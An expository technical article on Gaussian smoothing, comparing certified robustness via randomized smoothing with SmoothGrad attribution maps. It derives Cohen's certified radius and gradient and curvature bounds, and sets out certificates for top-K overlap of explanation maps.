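# Gaussian smoothing in certified robustness and in explanations: what they share and where they diverge

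## Two uses of random noise: certifying a prediction and steadying an explanation

Gaussian smoothing means running a neural network on many copies of the same input, each with fresh random noise added, and averaging the results. Researchers use it for two purposes. Randomized smoothing averages a classifier's decisions, with a proof that the averaged decision will not change if someone alters the input by less than a certain amount. SmoothGrad averages explanations of a decision, typically pictures marking the pixels that mattered most, to produce a cleaner picture. Both methods draw the noise from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, whose standard deviation σ, the noise scale, sets how far a typical input value moves. Despite this similarity, researchers disagree about whether the proof carries over from decisions to explanations.

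### From class scores to attribution maps

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier, the input is a row of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. A standard picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that much of this field uses to test its methods, measures 224 by 224 pixels and so consists of 150,528 numbers. The network uses these numbers to compute a class score for every label and returns the label with the highest score.

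If one of the image's 150,528 numbers increases by a tiny amount, the score for a class such as "gazelle" changes by some multiple of that amount. This multiple is the partial derivative of the score with respect to that number, and the gradient is the list of all these multiples. Since the gradient has the same shape as the image, it can be drawn as an image.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the usual reason for reading that drawing as an explanation. In a linear classifier the score for class $c$ is $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, and the size of each weight in $w$ plainly measures how much the matching pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear over the whole space of images. Close to one particular image, however, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient at that image:

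$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each entry, kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel and drew the result as brightness. This is an attribution map (many papers say "saliency map" or "sensitivity map"), an explanation that scores each input feature by its importance to the prediction. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. The maps carry some information about where objects are. Although the network had trained only on image labels, the maps and a colour-based segmentation step located objects in a 2013 ImageNet contest with an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner.

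The weak point in the reasoning is the word "close", because the linear approximation holds in some neighbourhood of the image, but the argument does not specify its size.

### Small changes that alter the answer

In the same month, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a tiny change to an image can make a deep network mislabel it. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network return a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

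Random changes are far less harmful than chosen ones. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one small network misclassified every training image after a chosen distortion averaging 0.058 per pixel. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this mostly with arithmetic. In a linear score $w^\top x$, a change $\eta$ to the input adds $w^\top \eta$. If each of $n$ input values can move by at most $\epsilon$, moving each by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. With $n$ in the hundreds of thousands, invisible moves can add up to a large change in the score. Random moves largely cancel, because their expected contribution is zero. The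 paper argues that deep networks are linear enough for the same method to work, with the gradient of the training loss in place of the weights. Its best-known example changes a picture of a panda by only 0.007 per value, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that the network's confidence was 57.7% in "panda" before the change and 99.3% in "gibbon" after it.

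### Small changes that alter only the explanation

An adversarial example in this sense is detectable in principle, because its predicted label is wrong. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes that alter the attribution map but not the predicted label. They chose the change $\delta$ to make the map at $x+\delta$ as different as possible from the map at $x$, without moving any input value by more than $\epsilon$.

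Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 correctly classified ImageNet pictures and a ready-made network, SqueezeNet, and attacked three kinds of explanation map: the plain gradient; integrated gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one; and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference image back through the layers. One attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest, and another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. Each ran for 300 small steps and kept the most damaging picture that still had its original label. As a baseline, they also moved every pixel up or down at random by the attack size $\epsilon$. In the workshop version of the paper, they plot attack sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, so the largest is about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale.

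They measured the damage by counting how many of the 1,000 most important pixels before the change were still among the 1,000 most important after it. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, call this measure top-K overlap, where K can be any number of top features. They sensibly prefer ranks to raw values because software nearly always rescales a map before displaying it, so absolute magnitudes mean little to the viewer.

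At size 8, random changes alone brought the average overlap below 30% for all three kinds of map. The targeted attacks did much more damage, changing maps significantly even at size 2. In one case, the network's confidence in "hay" rose from 66.2% to 99.6% even as its map became meaningless.

Even when random changes reduce the overlap to well under 30%, much of the map can remain recognisable. A thousand pixels is only about 2% of a 224-by-224 picture, so two unrelated maps would share about 20 of their top 1,000 pixels by chance, and a bright spot that moves by one pixel counts as a complete miss. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes disturbed local pockets of the map without substantially changing its overall shape. Random noise is therefore enough to discredit claims about individual pixels, but it took a deliberate attack on the centre of mass to discredit the whole map.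 That attack moved the bright region somewhere else, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that this displacement matched people's impression of change better than the overlap did.

A linear classifier shows that the two weaknesses are separate. It has many adversarial examples, as the arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues shows, but no attack can change its gradient map, because the gradient is $w$ everywhere. A gradient map can change only where the score function curves. To a first approximation, a change $\delta$ to the input alters the gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. For 1,000 small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction in which the score changes fastest with the direction in which the map changes fastest. The two were generally close to perpendicular, so an attacker can change either the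 score or the map with little effect on the other. The scrambled map contains no computational error, since it is the correct gradient at the altered picture.

*eXIAA* (2025) attacked the explanations of several architectures, including newer ones that tolerate noisy inputs better, and found that this tolerance did not seem to extend to the explanations. Evidence is mixed on whether training on adversarial examples makes explanations more stable. Levine and colleagues observed that it did not make saliency maps robust, whereas *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that it typically makes maps more stable under small input changes, but that they can still change noticeably under perturbations that preserve the prediction. A claim of stability therefore needs to specify what is stable and under which change.

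### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad predates the attack on explanations by a few months and addressed a more modest problem, the messy look of gradient maps. These maps tend to highlight the object roughly and scatter bright specks over the rest of the picture. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows that ordinary training still produces such maps for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier.

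Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, considered two possible causes of the specks. The network might really rely on pixels scattered across the image, or the gradient might fluctuate so sharply between nearby points that its value at any one point is nearly arbitrary. They gave suggestive evidence for the second by moving an image a very short way in a random direction and plotting the partial derivatives at one pixel. The derivatives varied widely along the way, even though people could not tell the first image from the last and the network classified every step correctly.

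If that is the cause, a local average of the gradient should be more informative than the gradient itself. SmoothGrad approximates such an average with $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a fresh draw of noise, independent for every input value. The averaging leaves the network unchanged and also works with other gradient-based maps, including integrated gradients.

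Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye. They said there is no ground truth for scoring an attribution map, so they inspected a random sample of 200 pictures and asked whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. By that standard, SmoothGrad consistently did better than both the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They also checked whether the map for each class highlighted the right object in pictures containing two, and again preferred SmoothGrad.

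Looking right to a person is a doubtful test of an explanation, though. If the specks were faithful, averaging would remove something true and leave a map that merely matches what people expect. Smilkov and colleagues could not rule this out. They called their account of the noise a conjecture and allowed that the sharpening might have another cause. They also gave no bound on how far the averaged map could move when someone changes the input. This is unsurprising, since no one had yet published an attack on such maps. Ghorbani and colleagues later published one but did not test it on SmoothGrad. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the remedy for manipulated maps is a Lipschitz condition, which limits the change in a map to a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and SmoothGrad approximates this condition.

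### Randomized smoothing

Random noise at first did little to defend predictions. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise added, it still misclassified 86.2% of their adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network with no special training. Training on adversarial examples cut the figure to 17.9%.

Randomized smoothing adds the noise when the classifier is in use, and counts the answers. One starts from any classifier at all, the base classifier. To label a picture, one makes many noisy copies, runs the base classifier on each and treats every answer as a vote. The smoothed classifier is the one that returns the label with the most votes. (Strictly, it returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give under the noise, and a finite count of votes estimates which label that is.)

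Suppose "gazelle" takes 90% of the votes. An adversary who shifts the picture slightly also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost entirely, so the vote shares change only a little and "gazelle" stays ahead. The next section gives the proof. The result is a certificate, a guarantee that the smoothed classifier's label stays the same for every change up to a given size. The largest size covered is the certified radius, and a wider lead gives a larger one. Size is usually measured by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values. Because the vote shares come from a sample, the certificate holds with a stated statistical confidence, which can be made as high as desired by taking more votes or accepting a smaller radius.

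A few groups had already proposed voting under noise as a defence, but without proving anything about it. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first guarantee. Differential privacy adds randomness to computations on a database so that changing one record can alter the distribution of outputs only slightly. The paper treated the picture as the database and its pixels as the records, so the privacy bound also limited how much an attacker could change the prediction. Earlier certified defences had depended on the internal details of particular networks and had worked only on small ones, but this one worked on a network large enough for ImageNet.

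*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) then used Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, to prove a larger radius from the same votes. Both guarantees were still loose, because the smoothed classifier was always more robust than either guarantee showed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave a tight guarantee for Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance, meaning that no larger radius can be proved from the vote shares alone. Some base classifier with exactly those shares has a smoothed version whose prediction changes just beyond that radius. Cohen and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier that was provably correct on 49% of test pictures under any change smaller than 0.5 in Euclidean distance.

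These guarantees apply only to the label that the smoothed classifier returns. The base classifier, run without noise, is as easy to fool as before, and the argument does not involve attribution maps. Cohen and colleagues mention SmoothGrad in passing, as an earlier observation about noise and readable maps.

Levine and colleagues tried in the same year to prove a guarantee for the averaged map itself. A second view is that the proof should cover the prediction that the explanation supports, not the map. A third view accepts that smoothing makes a map steadier but holds that it also makes the map less faithful to the original network. The three positions differ on what has been shown to be stable after the noise is averaged out.

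## The mathematics both methods share, and where it stops

One function, the smoothed score, links randomized smoothing to SmoothGrad. Let $f(x)$ be a score between 0 and 1 that a network gives to one class at input $x$. The smoothed score is its average over noisy copies of $x$:

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

In randomized smoothing, $f$ is a hard label, equal to 1 where the base classifier returns the class and 0 elsewhere, so $F$ is the probability that the base classifier returns the class under Gaussian noise. For SmoothGrad, $f$ must be a graded score with a gradient, such as the probability the network assigns to the class.

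Below, $\varphi(t)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $t$, and $\Phi(t)$ is the area under the curve to the left of $t$. The inverse, $\Phi^{-1}$, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)\approx -1.28$.

### Cohen's radius

Suppose class A has at least a share $p_A$ of the votes at $x$, every other class has at most $p_B$, and someone then adds a change $\delta$ to the input. We know only these vote shares about the base classifier, so a guarantee must hold for the worst base classifier that has them, which Cohen and colleagues identify.

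The change moves the Gaussian cloud of noisy copies from $x$ to $x+\delta$. At any point $z$, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^\top (z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$, and it rises steadily with that distance. The worst base classifier for A therefore places all of A's votes where the ratio is lowest, on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$:

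$$\{z : \delta^\top(z-x) \le \sigma\|\delta\|\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\}$$

The boundary sits where this half-space contains a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. No other region with the same share gives A fewer votes at $x+\delta$. Any such region must replace part of the half-space with a piece from beyond the boundary that is equally probable under the original cloud. The ratio is higher there, so the swap can only increase A's votes. This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which originally identified the best test for telling two distributions apart.

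The rest is bookkeeping. Moving the centre of the cloud by $\|\delta\|$ brings it $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ standard deviations nearer to the boundary, so A keeps at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$ of the votes. By the mirror image of the same argument, a rival class reaches at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. Since $\Phi$ is an increasing function, A stays ahead as long as the first bracket exceeds the second, which means

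$$\|\delta\| < R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the certified radius is 0.64. If no rival label has more than 5% of the votes, the radius grows to 0.73. Cohen and colleagues do not use this refinement in practice. Their procedure guesses the winning label from 100 votes, then uses 100,000 new votes to find a lower confidence limit for $p_A$. It sets $p_B = 1-p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

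The worst case is thus a linear classifier. Cohen and colleagues show that, for a two-class linear base classifier, smoothing leaves every prediction unchanged and $R$ equals the exact distance from the input to the decision boundary.

### A limit on how fast the smoothed score can change

The half-space argument also works for graded scores. One can treat a score of 0.7 at $z$ as a coin that votes for the class 70% of the time, and the lemma already allows base classifiers that answer at random. So for every $f$ between 0 and 1, $F(x+\delta)$ is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(F(x)) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. Exchanging the two inputs gives the matching upper limit, and together they say that

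$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(F(x+\delta)) - \Phi^{-1}(F(x))\right| \le \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}$$

Measured in standard deviations, the smoothed score changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, whatever the network. Cohen and colleagues credit this more general lemma to two papers that followed theirs in 2019, Levine and colleagues' paper on certified interpretation and *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. The second paper also improved the certificates by training on attacks aimed at the smoothed classifier. Cohen's theorem follows directly from the lemma, because on this scale the leading class's score falls by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance and the rival's rises by at most as much, so the gap between them closes no faster than $2/\sigma$.

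Letting $\delta$ shrink to nothing turns the lemma into a limit on the gradient of the smoothed score:

$$\|\nabla F(x)\| \le \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(F(x)))}{\sigma}$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the gradient's length is at most $0.1755/0.5 = 0.351$ when $F = 0.9$. This bound is largest at $F = 0.5$, where it is 0.798, and shrinks as $F$ approaches 0 or 1.

### SmoothGrad as an exact gradient

There are two ways to compute $\nabla F$. One can hold the noise fixed and let $f$ slide past it, which means averaging the gradient of $f$ over the noisy copies. Or one can hold $f$ fixed and let the Gaussian cloud slide. In that case only the bell curve needs differentiating, and its gradient is the curve itself multiplied by $(z-x)/\sigma^2$. Both describe the same function, so the results agree:

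$$\nabla F(x) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)]$$

SmoothGrad estimates the middle expression. For a bounded, differentiable score $f$, its map therefore converges to the exact gradient of the smoothed score $F$ as the number of noisy copies grows. Separate studies measure how much this gradient differs from that of $f$ as the noise level increases.

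The right-hand expression requires no derivatives. One runs the network on noisy copies of the input, multiplies each noise pattern by the score it produced, and averages the results. Patterns that raise the score get more weight, so the average points in a direction that increases the score.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, found that this second recipe is also a form of LIME, a popular explanation method that queries a model on perturbed copies of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs. Their variant for continuous inputs, C-LIME, perturbs the input with Gaussian noise and fits a linear function by ordinary least squares. With unlimited samples, the fitted weight for each input value is its covariance with the score divided by the variance of the noise, which is the right-hand expression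 again. An auditor who can only query a model can therefore, in principle, recover the same map as one who can compute its gradients.

The paper's theorem is too broad because it covers any function. The averaged gradient equals the other two quantities only if $f$ has no jumps. Kinks are allowed, so ReLU networks, which are continuous and piecewise linear, qualify. For a hard label, the averaged gradient is zero, while the C-LIME weights generally are not.

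Agarwal and colleagues checked the equivalence on small networks with ten nodes per hidden layer. One predicted bankruptcy from 15 financial measures of Polish companies, another predicted purchases from 11 measures of online shopping sessions, and a third classified simulated points in two dimensions. With noise as large as a typical feature's spread, the SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations converged by about 100 noisy copies, far fewer than the theory required. To test stability, they compared the explanation at each test point with those at ten random neighbours and recorded the largest difference. SmoothGrad's difference levelled off near zero at around 200 copies, sooner than C-LIME's. However, random neighbours are a mild test, as the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues on ordinary gradient maps show, and results from networks this small are weak evidence about image classifiers.

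The same paper also states a worst-case guarantee that, if the gradient of $f$ is never longer than $L$, the expected map from either method changes by at most $L/(2\sigma)$ per unit of distance between inputs. This constant is too small. The theorem does not require scores between 0 and 1, so it covers $f(x)=|x|$, whose slope never exceeds 1 in size. The smoothed slope of this function is $2\Phi(x/\sigma)-1$, which changes at a rate of $0.798/\sigma$ at zero, above the claimed maximum of $0.5/\sigma$. The proof drops a factor of two when it bounds the difference between two averages by the distance between their distributions. Restoring that factor gives a bound of $L/\sigma$, and a direct calculation tightens it to $0.798L/\sigma$, which $|x|$ attains. More noise still gives a steadier map, and the bound still does not depend on the number of input values.

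For a deep network, the steepest slope $L$ is intractable to compute exactly, and the upper bounds people can compute are typically very large, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*.

### How fast the gradient can turn

A bound that does not involve $L$ comes from the range of the score alone. Differentiating the bell curve a second time, again with $f$ held fixed, gives the second derivative of $F$ in the direction of any unit vector $u$:

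$$u^\top \nabla^2 F(x)\, u = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[f(x+\varepsilon)\,(Z^2 - 1)\right], \qquad Z = \frac{u^\top \varepsilon}{\sigma}$$

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, prove the general version, in which derivatives of every order come from the base classifier's outputs. Here $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. Since $f$ lies between 0 and 1, the average is largest when $f=1$ wherever $Z^2-1$ is positive and $f=0$ elsewhere. The largest value is therefore

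$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\int_1^\infty (z^2-1)\,\varphi(z)\,dz = \frac{2\varphi(1)}{\sigma^2} \approx \frac{0.484}{\sigma^2}$$

because $-z\varphi(z)$ is an antiderivative of $(z^2-1)\varphi(z)$. The opposite choice of $f$ gives the same number with a minus sign. A bound on the second derivative in every direction is also a bound on how fast the whole gradient vector can change, so

$$\|\nabla F(x+\delta) - \nabla F(x)\| \le \frac{0.484}{\sigma^2}\,\|\delta\|$$

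This is a stability guarantee for an idealised SmoothGrad map, and it holds for every network whose score stays between 0 and 1, but the changes it allows are large. For the earlier input with $F = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the gradient is at most 0.351 long, and the bound allows it to change by $0.484/0.25 = 1.94$ per unit of distance. At a distance of 0.1, the change is at most 0.194, which keeps a gradient of the maximum length within about 33 degrees of its original direction. Beyond a distance of $0.351/1.94 = 0.18$, the allowed change exceeds the gradient's length and the bound no longer excludes any direction, although Cohen's theorem certifies the label out to 0.64. For a shorter gradient, this happens at a smaller distance.

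Adding noise does not close the gap. If the vote share stays at 0.9, the label's radius is $1.28\sigma$ and the gradient's direction is protected within a radius of at most $0.36\sigma$, so both scale in proportion to $\sigma$.

The value 0.18 describes the bound, not a distance at which gradients actually turn. The bound combines two extremes that cannot occur together. Only a half-space gives the longest possible gradient, and its smoothed gradient points the same way everywhere. The curvature reaches $0.484/\sigma^2$ only when $F$ is about 0.32 or 0.68, at points where the gradient is zero. A sharper analysis could improve the bound somewhat.

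However, the label's certified radius does not cover the explanation map. For example, a base classifier might return class A whenever two particular input values lie inside a circle of radius 1.07, and ignore every other value. Let the smoothing noise have $\sigma = 0.5$. If an input is 0.05 from the circle's centre in the first value only, the smoothed gradient points straight back to the centre by symmetry, so the map puts all the importance on the first value. If it is 0.05 away in the second value only, the map puts all the importance on the second. These two inputs are 0.07 apart, and each has about 90% of the votes for A and a certified radius of about 0.6, yet their explanations have no feature in common.

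The gradient in this example has a length of only about 0.046, so hardly anything has changed in absolute terms. But after the usual rescaling for display, the viewer would see two completely different pictures.

### Using the gradient to enlarge the certificate

The smoothed gradient can in turn strengthen the guarantee for the label. Mohapatra and colleagues and Levine and colleagues independently found the same certificate for this in 2020. Cohen's worst case, the half-space, has the longest gradient that its vote share allows. If the measured gradient is shorter, the base classifier cannot be a half-space, and the worst case is less favourable to the attacker. In the new worst case, class A occupies a slab between two parallel boundaries perpendicular to the gradient. Some of the opposing votes then lie beyond one boundary, and an attack that moves the input toward the other boundary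 does not reach them.

The certified radius increases most when the gradient is zero. The slab is then centred on the input, with half of the opposing votes on each side. In the running example, the radius rises from 0.64 to 0.82. The table applies the formulas above to three vote shares, with $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Vote share $F$ | Label radius from $F$ alone | Label radius if the gradient is known to be zero | Longest possible gradient | Farthest distance at which the curvature bound can protect the gradient's direction |
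|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.773 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.351 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 0.053 | 0.03 |

A flat spot in the smoothed score therefore strengthens the guarantee for the label, because the score cannot fall quickly there, but weakens the guarantee for the map, because a small change can turn a short gradient vector sharply. As far as these bounds go, a large certified radius suggests that the accompanying gradient map is less steady.

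The practical gains for the label itself are small, and Levine and colleagues present this as a negative result. Their certificate is tight, so no other use of the same two measurements can improve it. Mohapatra and colleagues also calculate that a useful high-confidence estimate of the whole gradient vector, from hard labels, would take about 10 billion noisy copies for a CIFAR picture and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet picture. The certificate needs only the gradient's length, which takes far fewer copies, but Levine and colleagues still saw no significant increase in radius below 10 million copies when they tested their version on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They then devised a variant that needs fewer copies by evaluating each noise pattern together with its opposite. It produced modest improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most clearly with a million copies.

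Mohapatra and colleagues had more success with other kinds of change. Their certified region stretches in the direction in which the score rises, so it is no longer a ball. This barely helps when an attacker may move in any direction, but it helps considerably when the attacker may alter only the red channel, or when the size of an attack is the sum of its absolute changes. They also prove that all the derivatives at one point together determine the smoothed score everywhere, so in theory using ever more derivatives would yield an exact certificate. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) reports that existing certificates of this family stop at second-order information because higher-order information is hard to exploit, and it uses a different source of extra information.

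The gradient has proved more valuable for regression, where a model predicts a number and the certificate limits how far that number can move. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, measure the variance $C$ of the base model's outputs under noise and the length $G$ of the smoothed gradient. If the outputs have no fixed range, the smoothed prediction moves by at most

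$$\sqrt{C - \sigma^2 G^2}\,\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2} - 1 - R^2/\sigma^2} + RG$$

when the input moves by $R$. For small $R$ the last term dominates, so a short gradient directly limits the movement. Without the gradient, the limit is roughly $\sqrt{C}\,R/\sigma$, which charges the whole variance to the attacker's direction. Regression certificates often concern radii much smaller than $\sigma$, which probably explains why the gradient is worth more here than in classification.

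Zhang and Frank tested a tighter version for outputs with a known range on a network that estimates the rotation of a handwritten digit. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, the mean certified radius over 100 digits was 0.210 with the gradient and 0.090 without it, each at its best noise scale. For a model that estimates age from a face, with a tolerance of six years, the figures were 2.152 and 1.651. These certificates give a weaker guarantee than Cohen's because their confidence intervals are only approximately valid for a finite number of samples. In a separate check, an attack succeeded inside the certified radius for 2 of 100 digits.

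### Where the identity stops

The claims so far about maps apply to the exact gradient of a smoothed score between 0 and 1. The maps people compute differ from this gradient in several ways.

The two methods diverge most clearly on hard labels. The votes in Cohen's theorem come from a function that is flat except at its jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and SmoothGrad would return a blank map. The vote share does have a gradient, but it can be computed only by weighting the noise patterns. Very steep scores cause nearly the same problem. Levine and colleagues describe a score that rises in such a narrow band that its slope along some direction is $2N$ with probability $1/(2N)$ and zero otherwise. The true average slope is 1, but more often than not, all $N$ noisy copies in a sample will miss the band, giving an estimate of zero.

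Using the network's probabilities instead of its votes avoids the blank map, but SmoothGrad then explains a slightly different function from the one certified, because an average of probabilities is not a share of votes. Suppose a two-class network gives "gazelle" a probability of 0.55 on 60% of the noisy copies and 0.05 on the rest. "Gazelle" wins the vote with 60%, but its average probability is only 0.35, so SmoothGrad would explain a score that favours the other class. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* describes a group of certification methods that avoid this mismatch by predicting the class with the highest average probability. For those methods, the certificate and the idealised SmoothGrad map concern the same function.

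Many networks compute a raw class score, or logit, before converting it to a probability, and a logit can take any value. The gradient identity still holds for logits if the averages are finite, but the numerical limits of 0.351 and 0.484 do not, because both assume a range of width 1. If the scores have a known range of width $W$, both limits can be multiplied by $W$, but without a range there is no numerical limit. Converting logits to probabilities before averaging restores the limits but changes the map. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so the copies on which the network is least sure get the most weight in the average.

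The effect of taking absolute values or squares depends on whether it is done before or after averaging. The original SmoothGrad averages signed gradients, and software usually takes absolute values afterwards for display, as Levine et al. (2019) note. The bound still holds, because taking absolute values never increases the distance between two maps. A second version squares each gradient entry before averaging. If a pixel's derivative is $+1$ on half of the copies and $-1$ on the other half, its signed average is 0 and its average square is 1. The average square is not a derivative of $F$, so nothing proved above about $\nabla F$ applies to it.

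Levine and colleagues obtain a guarantee in another way. They rescale the absolute gradient at each noisy copy so that its largest entry is 1, which puts every entry between 0 and 1. Each entry of the map can then serve as $f$ in the $\Phi^{-1}$ lemma. The average can no longer be interpreted as a gradient, but Cohen's formula now applies to the order of pixel scores. If two pixels have average scores $a > b$, their order stays the same for every change to the input smaller than $\frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(a) - \Phi^{-1}(b))$.

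The remaining obstacle is the number of values to be ordered. A label depends only on the margin between the two highest-scoring classes, which good training can make wide. An ImageNet map has 150,528 entries. If their scores were evenly spread between 0 and 1, neighbours would differ by less than 0.00001, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the formula would protect the order of two neighbours near the middle against changes of about 0.000004. The smallest step in an ordinary image file is roughly a thousand times larger. Certifying the complete ranking is therefore impractical, and Levine and colleagues instead guaranteed a minimum top-K overlap.

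## Certifying a whole attribution map

On the first view, an explanation needs no special theory. An attribution method takes an image and returns a list of scores, which can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each score is then a bounded function of the image, like the class scores in randomized smoothing. By the $\Phi^{-1}$ lemma of the previous section, averaging such a function over Gaussian noise limits how fast it can change. The proof doesn't depend on the network's layers or the attribution method's formula.

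Levine and colleagues developed this idea in their 2019 paper on certified interpretation. The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues leave the label unchanged, so a defence that protects only the label does not stop them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) give a dermatology example in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*. A classifier classifies a skin lesion, and its map shows the doctor which region led to the diagnosis. If an attacker moves the highlighted region without changing the diagnosis, the doctor may treat the wrong patch of skin.

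### From pairs of pixels to top-K overlap

Let $\bar h_i(x)$ be the score of pixel $i$ averaged over noisy copies of $x$, and let $\rho$ be the largest Euclidean change that the guarantee should cover. (Levine and colleagues score every colour value separately, so an ImageNet picture has 150,528 "pixels" in this sense.) They define a floor function,

$$L(z) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right)$$

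and prove that if $L(\bar h_i(x)) \ge \bar h_j(x)$, pixel $i$ still scores at least as high as pixel $j$ at every input within $\rho$ of $x$. This is the ordering rule from the previous section, solved for the score instead of the radius. Cohen's theorem compares classes that compete for the same votes, whereas two pixels can both score high or both score low. The $\Phi^{-1}$ lemma covers this case because it treats each score separately.

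For example, if $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\rho = 0.03$, then $2\rho/\sigma = 0.4$. A pixel with an average score of 0.80 lies 0.84 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. Subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.44, which corresponds to a score of 0.67, so the pixel stays above every pixel that now scores below 0.67.

In practice, the average comes from a finite number $q$ of noisy copies. Levine and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average can stray from the true one, to find an error margin $c$ that holds for all $n$ pixels at once with probability $p$:

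$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2n/(1-p)\big)}{2q}}, \qquad \hat L(z) = L(z-c) - c$$

The corrected floor $\hat L$ subtracts the margin twice because the higher score may be an overestimate and the lower one an underestimate. For an ImageNet picture at 95% confidence, 8,192 copies give a margin of $c = 0.031$, which lowers the threshold in the example from 0.67 to about 0.60. The table shows the results for other scores and for 50 copies, where $c = 0.395$.

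| Pixel's average score | Highest score it provably outranks, exact average | With 8,192 noisy copies | With 50 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 | none |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.29 | none |
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 | none |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | none | none |

The number of pixels hardly affects the margin, because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. An ImageNet image has 192 times as many values as a 28-by-28 handwritten digit, but its margin is only 23% wider.

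Certifying the full ranking is impractical, but guaranteeing top-K overlap needs only one comparison. Levine and colleagues sort the scores and find the largest $i$, up to $K$, for which the $i$-th highest score provably stays above the $(2K-i)$-th. At least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels then remain in the top $K$.

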